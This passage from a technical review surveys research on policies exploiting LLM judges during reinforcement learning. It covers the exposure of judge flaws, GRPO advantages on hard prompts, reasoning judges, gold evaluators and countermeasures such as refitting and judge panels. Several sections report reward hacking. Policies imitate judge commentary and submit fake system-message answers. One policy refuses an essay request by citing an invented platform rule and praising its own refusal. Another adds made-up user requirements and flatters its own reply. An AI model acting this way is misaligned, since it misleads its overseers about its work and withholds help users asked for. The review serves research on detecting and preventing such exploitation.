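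The policy learned to write in an authoritative tone, declare problems flawed, and insert commentary that imitated the judge's assessments. This imitation appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. During training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Kenton and colleagues could see the peak only because they had the correct answers. In a task without correct answers to check against, a developer would have seen the reward keep improving.

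### Which error the policy exploits first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used the two conditions for exploitation to predict which of a judge's errors a policy would find. They define the *exposure* of a flaw as

exposure = N · p · FPR

where N is the number of outputs per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's outputs with the flaw, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on it. Exposure is therefore the number of flawed outputs that the judge should reward per step at the start of training. With 256 outputs per step, a flaw that occurs in 0.5% of outputs and gets past the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2. A flaw that occurs in 4% of outputs and gets past the judge 30% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. The policy should exploit the second flaw first. The judge is only a third as likely to accept it, but the policy produces it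 eight times as often.

Lyu and colleagues tested 14 kinds of empty answer to mathematics problems, such as bare punctuation, an unsupported claim to be correct, and text made to look like a system message. The judges accepted some of these answers even though they were comparing each one with the correct answer. The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never wrote empty answers on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They rotated the rates across three starting policies, so that each kind was rare in one policy and common in another while the judge's false-positive rate stayed the same.

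The 36 main runs used seven judges. A flaw counted as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the first flaw to reach that level had the highest exposure, which is the false-positive rate multiplied by the rate of production. That flaw also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of these runs and the highest rate of production in 2. In 5 runs, it had the highest value for neither.

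Exposure also predicted when a flaw would start to spread rapidly. The judge had rewarded each flaw between 234 and 804 times before that point, so a flaw with twice the exposure reached it in roughly half as many steps.

Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions, before ten further runs, of which flaw the policy would exploit. In six runs, they planted only two flaws, chosen so that exposure predicted one and either the false-positive rate or the rate of production predicted the other. The policy exploited the flaw predicted by exposure in all six. In the other four runs, they blocked one flaw by rule and predicted which one the policy would exploit next. Exposure predicted the next flaw correctly in three of these runs, and the false-positive rate in none.

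A judge's general accuracy did not reliably predict whether policies would exploit it. A fine-tuned version of one judge was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted two of the planted flaws much more often. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three.

Exposure predicts only the first flaw to take off, because it describes the policy before training. Once that flaw appears in most outputs, a second flaw can overtake it if the policy still produces the second occasionally and the judge accepts it more often than the first. This happened in several runs, in one case only 10 steps after the first flaw had taken off.

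These experiments trained one small policy without a KL penalty, and the researchers planted the flaws themselves. The results are good evidence that both factors matter, but they don't show how often such flaws arise when nobody plants them. A developer also can't calculate the exposure of a flaw that nobody has thought to look for.

### Why hard prompts matter

Lyu and colleagues trained policies on two sets of problems: hard ones, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Among the runs with planted flaws, policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 21 on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones.

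GRPO's normalisation offers an explanation. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of a group of 8 outputs, giving each accepted output a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean reward is q, and the squared deviations from it add up to 8q(1 − q). Dividing by 7, the usual correction for a small sample, and taking the square root gives the standard deviation. An accepted output is 1 − q above the mean, so its advantage is

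A = (1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q) / 7) = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

| Accepted outputs out of 8 | q | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.35 |

On a hard problem, a flawed answer may be the only one the judge accepts, and the update then pushes the policy strongly towards it. The push is weaker on an easy problem, where the judge also accepts several correct answers. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of outputs on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so an accepted flawed answer had an advantage about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems.

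Rejected attempts count too. If the judge accepts a flaw with probability FPR and accepts a share q₀ of the policy's outputs overall, the flaw's average advantage is roughly

(FPR − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

With a false-positive rate of 0.6, this is 1.0 when q₀ is 0.2 and −0.08 when q₀ is 0.64. Training would encourage the flaw on hard problems and slightly discourage it on easy ones. This may also explain the one wrong prediction in the blocking test. The judge accepted the predicted flaw 30% of the time, barely above its overall acceptance rate of 26%, and the flaw never spread.

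The two sets of problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the difference in advantages. But the difference remained among problems from a single source.

### Does the judge or the capability gap set the pace?

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". On this account, its severity depends on the gap in capability between the two. When they weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, the policy exploited it sooner. But this change both lowered the judge's quality and widened the gap, so the result is equally consistent with the view that only the judge's quality matters.

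Separating the two accounts requires different judges with similar gaps. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested 12 pairings of policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with judges from several model families. Each judge saw a school mathematics problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the solution was right. The reward came from the probability the judge gave to "yes".

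No pairing of policy and judge gained more than 4 percentage points in average accuracy on held-out problems, measured with the policy always choosing its most likely next token. Yet the judge came to accept a larger share of answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded its acceptance rate. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91% while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge, the same policy's accuracy fell to 2%.

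Wang measured the depth of exploitation as the share of the judge's remaining room for error that the policy had used up:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR₀ is the false-positive rate before training. A rise in the rate from 0.265 to 0.86 gives an h of 0.81. Across the 12 pairings, exploitation late in training tended to be shallower when the judge was initially better, with a correlation of −0.69 between depth and initial quality. Initial quality is the chance that the judge scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one before training. The correlation between depth and the capability gap was only −0.30, and its confidence interval included zero.

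One comparison directly contradicts the gap account, under which a judge 6.3 times as large as its policy should be at least as hard to exploit as one 4.9 times as large. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy reached an h of 0.5 after about 26 steps against a 3-billion-parameter judge, while the 1.5-billion-parameter policy needed about 90 steps against a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family. The better judge took longer to exploit, although it was smaller relative to its policy. A second planned comparison gave a result in the same direction.

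Still, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations with 12 pairings, partly because the measure of the gap is calculated from the judge's quality. The study also did not include a judge clearly weaker than its policy, which is the case that concerns Kenton and colleagues. Its one smaller judge solved 58.5% of the problems against the policy's 61%, and it came from a different model family. The evidence favours the judge's quality as the main influence on depth when the judge is at least as capable as the policy, but the question is open when the policy is far more capable than its judge.

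A judge's quality depends on its model family as well as its size. Three judges from different families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had final depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 against the same policy. Within each family, the larger judge was more resistant to exploitation. All the judges answered immediately, and a judge that reasons first may behave differently.

To test whether the judges caused the flat accuracy, Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. Accuracy rose by 0.054 for the larger policy (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096) and by 0.022 for the smaller one, whose interval included zero. So the judge's reward explains why the larger policy didn't improve, but the smaller policy might not have improved much under any reward in such a short run.

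Accuracy during training was misleading. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the share of correct answers among the sampled training outputs rose at first. In the four cases that Wang examined, this was mostly because the policy more often sampled the answers that were already its most likely ones. It had learned to solve few new problems. The same thing happened early in training when the correct answers were used as the reward.

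The wrong answers that the judges accepted were ordinary, fluent solutions. In one, every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Of 220 such answers, the first error was in setting up the problem in 127 and in a calculation in 54. These answers were usually no longer than the wrong answers that the judges rejected. This exploit differs from the empty answers in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, and a filter for empty answers would miss it.

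Some answers that exploit these errors also fool other judges. In Zhou's experiment, training against a Qwen judge raised a Llama judge's false-positive rate from 48% to 57% and a Gemma judge's from 76% to 92%. Wang found less transfer. Answers that exploited the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, while those that exploited larger Qwen judges fooled it to some extent.

### What changes when the judge compares pairs

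Lyu et al. and Wang both used judges that assess one answer at a time. The basic mechanism should carry over to pairwise judging, since the policy still has to produce a flawed output and the judge still has to favor it. But a single false-positive rate can't describe a pairwise judge's error, because the result also depends on the other output in the pair.

If the judge prefers a flawed output to an ordinary one with probability w, and two outputs of the same kind each win half the time, then the average win rate of flawed outputs is w − 0.5 higher than that of ordinary outputs, however common the flaw has become. Training therefore favours the flaw whenever w is above 0.5.

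The formula for hard prompts doesn't carry over directly, because the average win rate in a group is always 0.5. Difficulty can still matter because it affects the quality of the competing answers. Suppose a flawed answer beats a wrong one 70% of the time and a correct one 10% of the time. On Lyu and colleagues' hard problems, where about 17% of the policy's initial answers were correct, the flawed answer's win rate w would be 0.60 and the flaw would spread. On the easy ones, where 76% were correct, w would be 0.24 and the flaw would disappear.

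Comparing outputs has the advantage of not rewarding a flaw they share. If every reply ends with the same reassurance, the reassurance can't affect which reply wins. But that also means it isn't penalised, so the policy keeps it. Once a judge accepts every output, the policy has nothing more to learn from it, but a pairwise judge still has to pick a winner. The policy may then start to exploit whatever minor feature decides close comparisons, such as slightly greater length.

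Learning from pairs doesn't by itself prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Quality was measured by win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge. Zhou's policy also learned from pairs, although the judge had assessed each answer separately.

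Kenton and colleagues tested pairwise judging by showing the judge two solutions to the same problem. The policy exploited this judge faster than it exploited a judge shown a single solution, because the pairwise judge's preferences depended on factors other than correctness. Developers who expect comparisons to be safer may therefore be wrong, but the test covered only mathematics, where only the correctness of the final answer should have counted. The result could be different in conversation or creative writing, where the judge should also assess style.

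## Whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy

A judge's *accuracy* is the share of pairs in a fixed set where its choice matches a reference label. Its *usefulness as a reward* is how much the policy improves, by the true standard, when trained against it. Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy because measuring its usefulness requires a full training run for every candidate.

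When judges differ widely in quality, the more accurate ones tend to train better policies. *RoboReward* (2026) describes models that predict rewards from videos of simulated robots, where the simulator can also compute the exact reward. Smaller prediction errors correlated strongly with better robot policies. The correlation is weaker for language models. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), more accurate reward models tended to train better policies, but policies could differ a lot even when their reward models were about equally accurate. Accuracy predicted results better when the reward model only picked the best of several replies from a fixed policy than when PPO trained the policy against it.

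### Why accuracy and usefulness can part

A judge can be accurate on a test set but inaccurate on the policy's own replies, even before training changes those replies. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of replies from the policy and from other models, using a strong reward model as the ground truth.

| Training pairs written by the policy | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on other models' replies |
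|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model in the last row is the best of the five on other models' replies but the worst on the replies it would score in training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this one trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues compressed the true reward's scores without changing their order. The compressed reward ranked every pair correctly but improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. They prove that the time needed for a given gain grows at least with the inverse cube root of the scores' variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. Their main experiments used an algorithm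 that doesn't rescale rewards. GRPO does, so it would cancel a uniform compression. The less accurate reward models also kept their lead only for a while, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

How much a judge's error harms training depends on which output it affects. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that some errors barely matter and others speed up training. An error is usually harmless if the misjudged output still scores below the policy's average, because training won't make that output more likely. It is also harmless if the policy almost never produces the output.

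Less intuitively, a judge's errors can also help training. Suppose a policy writes an excellent reply 1% of the time (true reward 1), a mediocre one 20% of the time (0.8), and bad ones otherwise (−1). The average reward is −0.62. In Shang and colleagues' simplified model, the push on each reply is its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average), which is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the excellent reply and 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one. The mediocre reply comes to dominate, and training can stall there for a long time. If a judge wrongly gives the mediocre reply −1, an error that an accuracy test would count against the judge, the push on that reply becomes slightly negative and the policy moves straight towards the excellent one.

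A similar point holds for online DPO. Raychev and colleagues show that reversing a label changes the gradient of the loss for that pair by

β · ∇Δ

where Δ is the difference between the two replies' log-ratios in the DPO loss. This quantity varies from pair to pair, so two judges with the same number of errors can move the policy in different directions. Judges also differ in which pairs they contradict themselves on, and so in which pairs the developer discards.

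Shang and colleagues tried to use their theory to design a better accuracy measure. It doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when the worse reply still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and the new measure usually predicted the gains from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

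Verifiers that check answers against a reference have the same problem. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned verifier did well on a fixed test, but the policy exploited it and training collapsed, while training with the original version remained stable. Lyu and colleagues saw the same pattern with these two models. Across their 24 core runs, ranking judges from least to most accurate placed a random exploited case above a random unexploited one only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. Ranking by exposure did so 97% of the time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that verifiers that consistently misjudge outputs with a certain property can delay training, stall it or make it collapse, depending on the property, and that the overall error rate doesn't capture these differences.

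### Reasoning judges and a policy that learned to refuse

Reasoning judges do better than others on many accuracy tests, which makes them an obvious choice for providing the reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these judges also train better policies. Their gold evaluator, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 replies to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 judges to predict the scores.

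The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. The main reasoning judges, with 4 and 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then trained with GRPO on the reward

1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where s is the gold score and ŝ the judge's. A judge that is off by three points still earns 0.89. This second stage mostly taught the judges to follow the output format. Before it, 5% to 10% of their outputs were malformed, and afterwards fewer than 1% were.

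Liu and colleagues then used GRPO to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The gold evaluator scored them on 1,000 held-out prompts. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with the gold evaluator (100 is perfect and 0 is chance) and the gold evaluator's ratings of the policies trained with that judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold score |
|---|---|---|
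| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | ended in reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | ended in reward hacking |
| 4B, imitated gold reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, imitated gold reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |

Agreement didn't predict how the gold evaluator would rate the policies. The judge with the highest agreement trained policies that the gold evaluator ended up rating poorly, while a much smaller judge with lower agreement trained policies that it rated highly. Among the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges, agreement differed by less than a point between those that trained successful policies and those that didn't.

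Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold score fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the gold score's peak. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent the reward hacking by adding a KL penalty when training with the 14-billion-parameter judge, but this failed at every weight they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1. Giving that judge a rubric the gold evaluator had written for each instruction raised its agreement but did not help the policy.

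Longer reasoning helped. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges on the gold evaluator's reasoning at three levels of effort, which averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Agreement rose from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3. Policies trained with the shortest-reasoning judge showed the worst reward hacking, and those trained with the longest-reasoning judge scored highest. Even with reasoning, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge trained policies whose gold score eventually fell, though less severely than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

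The gold scores of the policies that succeeded rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. The researchers found the reason when they read the outputs of a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, citing a platform rule against writing text. It then marked the response as finished, added a note that the refusal was correct and well explained, and made up a rule that banned exactly this request. The gold evaluator treated the invented rule as real and gave the reply a 9. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs, and the policy used the same strategy in all of them.

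The gold evaluator was already prompted to give very low scores to text written to manipulate it. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to stop this trick, but failed. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares replies with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 39.1% on harder prompts and 89.6% on creative writing, just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. The two Qwen policies didn't do as well, which the researchers attributed to differences between the starting models.

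Liu and colleagues found the same gap between benchmark accuracy and usefulness with pairwise judges as with judges that score one reply at a time. Hu and colleagues had attributed the gap partly to pairwise judging, because turning comparisons into rewards takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter pairwise judges and rewarded each reply by its win rate within its group. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge, which was 90.0% accurate, ended in severe reward hacking, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge, which was 94.8% accurate, did well under the gold evaluator. Training took about six times as long as with single scores, so they ran no larger tests.

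The policy trained with the pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on its harder prompts, close to o3's scores on both. It had learned to add invented requirements to the user's instruction, meet them, and praise its own reply. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented requirements as the user's and mark down the other reply for not meeting them.

The reasoning judges delayed or prevented the fall in the gold score, but at least one of the high scores came from a policy that produced refusals, which is not a better policy for a user who wanted an essay. The slow rise before the jump may have been real improvement, but the study has no human ratings to confirm it.

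### More accurate judges, lower-rated policies

On short stories, Raychev and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result, with the less accurate verdict-only judges usually training the better policies. They measured policies in Elo points, a rating in which a lead of d points corresponds to a win probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The table shows how many rating points separated the best-rated policy trained with the verdict-only judge from the best-rated one trained with the reasoning judge, which was behind. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 300 means winning 85%.

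| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of verdict-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The policy trained with the verdict-only judge scored higher in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. Its average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. But the intervals cover only the uncertainty from the comparisons between stories. Each setting had one training run per judge, so some of the gaps could shrink or reverse in a repeat. The policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with verdict-only judges.

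A comparison within one judge's training gives a similar result. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several stages and trained a policy with each version. The version from step 300 was more accurate than the one from step 250 (82.3% versus 79.2%), but the earlier version trained the better policy. This comparison avoids the differences in format and training method between reasoning and verdict-only judges. However, it covers only one pair of checkpoints, and the researchers don't report repeated runs.

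Fine-tuning the reasoning judge helped at first. In a separate set of ratings, the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge reached a peak gold rating of 803, compared with 542 for the policy trained with the same judge before fine-tuning. Between steps 320 and 460, however, its gold rating fell from 803 to 501, while its own judge's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972. With verdict-only judges, fine-tuning raised the peak gold rating from 476 to 961, and the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge stayed ahead throughout.

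Larger judges usually trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the five best ratings averaged 1,467 with a verdict-only judge of 4 billion parameters, 1,513 with one of 8 billion and 1,630 with one of 14 billion. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter version did best, at 1,488 against 1,437 for the 14-billion one.

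Larger policies also reached higher peaks, but under a reasoning judge they peaked sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when training ended around step 460. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses faster, though Raychev and colleagues didn't test this.

They also varied β, the DPO coefficient that limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. With a verdict-only judge, the best gold rating rose from about 380 points at a β of 0.1 to about 1,120 at 0.002, the weakest limit they tried, though 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. These runs lasted only 260 steps, so they may have stopped before the policy with the weakest limit began to decline. Liu and colleagues also found that limiting the policy's movement, in their case with KL penalties, didn't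 improve the final gold score.

Highly rated policies also wrote repetitively. When both the policy and the verdict-only judge had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated checkpoint began with the same line. Duplicate lines were also more common in these stories than in those from the policy trained with the matching reasoning judge. A pairwise comparison can't penalise an opening that both stories share, and the gold evaluator didn't penalise it enough to stop the policy from getting the higher rating.

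Raychev and colleagues checked the main result with a second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It compared the best-rated policy trained with each kind of judge on 80 pairs of stories. It preferred the story from the policy trained with a verdict-only judge in 42 pairs, or 52.5%. The 95% interval runs from 42% to 63%, so the check doesn't show which policy is better.

But the check casts doubt on the size of the advantage. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the verdict-only policy's 135-point lead under the gold evaluator implies that it would win 69% of comparisons, but it won only 17 of 40 under the second judge. With 14-billion-parameter judges, its 269-point lead implies 82%, and it won 25 of 40. Both implied rates are above the upper limit of the second judge's interval. The second judge had a different prompt and saw each pair in only one order, so its verdicts aren't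 a better standard. Still, much of the lead seems to depend on which model is evaluating.

### Can both results be right?

Raychev and colleagues trained reasoning judges with GRPO alone, rewarding correct verdicts regardless of the reasoning behind them. When Liu and colleagues did the same, their reasoning judges failed too. Liu and colleagues' judges that did train highly rated policies had first learned to imitate the gold evaluator's reasoning. Raychev and colleagues suggest that GRPO alone may teach a judge reasoning that works on familiar pairs but fails on the policy's new outputs, though they didn't measure this.

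This would reconcile the results, but the studies differ in many other ways.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | general instructions | short stories |
| Gold evaluator | gpt-oss-120b, reasons first | fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, verdict only |
| Labels for the judges | about 164,000 scored replies | about 21,800 pairs |
| Form of judging | mostly single scores | pairs |
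| Policy update | GRPO | online DPO |
| Length of training | up to 1,200 steps | about 460 steps |

Pairwise judging alone can't explain the difference, because Liu and colleagues' reasoning judge also did better when comparing pairs. The length of training might explain it, since the gold scores of Liu and colleagues' policies jumped only after 700 to 1,000 steps, and Raychev and colleagues' main runs were shorter than that.

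Similarity between the judge and the gold evaluator could also explain both studies' results. In each, the judges that worked most like the gold evaluator trained the policies it rated highest. Liu and colleagues' gold evaluator produces long reasoning, which the winning judges had learned to imitate. Raychev and colleagues' gold evaluator gives only a verdict, and so did most of the winning judges, which came from the same model family and had also learned by imitating labels. A judge that closely resembles the gold evaluator probably shares more of its errors, so a policy that exploits those errors gets a high gold score. The gold evaluator marks down a policy that exploits the errors of a less similar judge. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility for their own study.

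If this explanation is right, neither study shows which kind of judge trains the policy people would prefer. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by training judges with and without imitation under several gold evaluators, some that reason and some that don't, and having people rate the resulting policies.

### What a gold evaluator can show

Researchers usually detect reward hacking from a growing gap between the judge's score and the gold score. Suppose a reply's true quality is q, the judge's error is e_J and the gold evaluator's error is e_G. The gap is

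(q + e_J) − (q + e_G) = e_J − e_G

If both models overrate a reply by six points, the gap between their scores is zero. A growing gap shows that at least one of them is increasingly wrong, but both can be wrong when the gap is small. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a reply that refused to write an essay could score close to the maximum with both. The gold score can also fall because the gold evaluator misjudges unfamiliar outputs, so the reliability of the familiar curve of rising and falling quality depends on that evaluator's accuracy.

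Using a different model as a check doesn't guarantee independent errors. The same kind of manipulation worked on both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 had a different prompt and compared pairs. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of models as the reference, which it describes as stronger than the training judges but not as ground truth. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which agreed with the panel 76% to 82% of the time, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. With gpt-oss-120b, which agreed 92% of the time, the two scores stayed close, though the panel still rejected 15% to 28% of the rubric points that this judge newly credited during training. The more accurate judge reduced reward hacking here, but Liu and colleagues' policy successfully manipulated the same model.

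In a few tasks, researchers can replace the gold evaluator with an exact calculation. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and a program can work out exactly which of them determined the decision. An explanation's true score depends on whether it cites those features and leaves out the others. Training on this score raised it from 0.73 to 0.87 on rules the model hadn't seen.

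The researchers then trained policies on flawed scores while tracking the true score. One scorer checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. The policy learned to cite almost every feature, which always passes this check, and its reported score reached 0.94 while its true score fell to 0.67. A scorer based on outdated rules gave average scores of only 0.62 and 0.46 at the end of its two training runs, but it ranked explanations nearly correctly, and its policies reached true scores of 0.88 and 0.84, similar to training on the true score. A language-model judge also did no measurable harm, with a final true score of 0.87, though it was tested in only one run.

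Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each scorer ranked a pair of explanations wrongly. This error rate predicted what kind of failure would follow when combined with whether the scorer tended to be too generous and how often it gave every output in a group the same reward. At the same error rate, scorers that were too generous did more damage. The size of the damage was less predictable. The loss from citing too many features was 0.22 points in the original setup but only 0.02 to 0.10 in ten further runs with other software and models.

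Accuracy helped predict the outcome here, but the test was unusual. The researchers had written explanations that cited every feature and included them in the test pairs. A scorer that rewarded this trick therefore lost accuracy before any policy had learned it. Liu and colleagues tested their judges on ordinary replies from other models, which probably included few refusals that cited an invented rule.

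## Measures against exploitation and what they achieve

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, KL penalties and rubrics did not stop policies from exploiting a judge, and larger judges only delayed it. Developers can change the judge in other ways, give less weight to doubtful verdicts, or look for exploitation before it spreads. Each of these measures works against only some kinds of error.

### Refitting the judge on new outputs

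A developer can keep a distilled reward model from going stale by repeatedly training the policy for a while, collecting labels on pairs of its new outputs and retraining the reward model.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of retraining a reward model and optimising a policy against it. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold evaluator and labelled new pairs for 1,000 instructions per round. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. When each round restarted from the initial policy, the fourth-round gold score stayed positive even at that divergence. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest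 ones. Gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four.

Refitting did not repair a policy that had already gone wrong. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, the average gold score stayed at or below zero throughout the third and fourth rounds. They think this happened because the policy's outputs had become less varied, leaving few better ones to reinforce.

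These results overstate what refitting would achieve with AI feedback, because the gold evaluator supplied the new labels. In RLAIF the judge supplies them, so refitting brings the reward model closer to the judge, including its errors. Policies also exploit live judges, which need no refitting. The survey by Wang and colleagues adds that updating the judge and the policy together can lead to exploitation that is just harder to see.

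A developer can also update the judge's instructions. *HarnessRL* (2026) describes a system in which one model call diagnoses a problem with the rubric, another proposes a change, and a third decides whether to accept it. If a criterion rewards something irrelevant, the new rubric must lower the scores of outputs already recorded from the current policy. Higher scores would not show that the change worked, since exploitation also raises scores.

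### Combining several judges

Several judges together can cancel errors that only one of them makes. Suppose two judges each wrongly accept 10% of bad outputs, and the developer rewards only what both accept. If their errors are independent, 1% of bad outputs get through. If their errors coincide, 10% get through and the second judge adds nothing. In general, if each judge accepts a share p of bad outputs and their verdicts on those outputs have correlation φ, the joint rate is

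p² + φ · p(1 − p)

With φ at 0.3, this gives 3.7%.

Averaging scores has a similar limit. If n judges' errors have the same variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If the correlation ρ between judges' errors is 0.3, averaging five judges leaves 44% of a single judge's error variance. Adding more judges can't reduce it below 30%, so even a very large panel does no better than about 3.3 independent judges. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for policies. As developers add unbiased reward models, the expected true reward approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of models. If the reward models share a bias, the policy converges on what that bias favours.

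Zhou tested a panel of three judges on the wrong answers of the mathematics policy that had trained on its own verdicts. The table shows how many of these answers each judge accepted, and how many all three would have accepted if their errors had been independent.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
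| All three, if independent | 24% | 47% |
| All three, measured | 44% | 55% |

Shared errors account for the gap between the last two rows. Judges with independent errors would still have jointly accepted 47% of wrong answers after training, because training against one judge had raised all three judges' acceptance rates. When Zhou rewarded the policy for satisfying all three, the share of wrong answers they jointly accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge that took no part in the training rose from 56% to 85%, while the policy's accuracy stayed the same.

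Averaging across evaluators didn't prevent exploitation either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator answered "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but in longer runs it fell sharply while the reward kept increasing. Adding three evaluators from other model families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

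Giving the evaluator the correct answer for some prompts did help. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of prompts had a known answer, and 1% worked nearly as well. One reason so few may suffice is that the reward was the logarithm of the probability of "Yes". Raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.10 to the reward, while a wrong answer that gets 0.001 because the evaluator has the correct one receives a reward of −6.9. Even if only 1% of prompts have a known answer, such penalties lower the average reward across all prompts by 0.07. Many more known answers might be needed if the rewards were 0 or 1.

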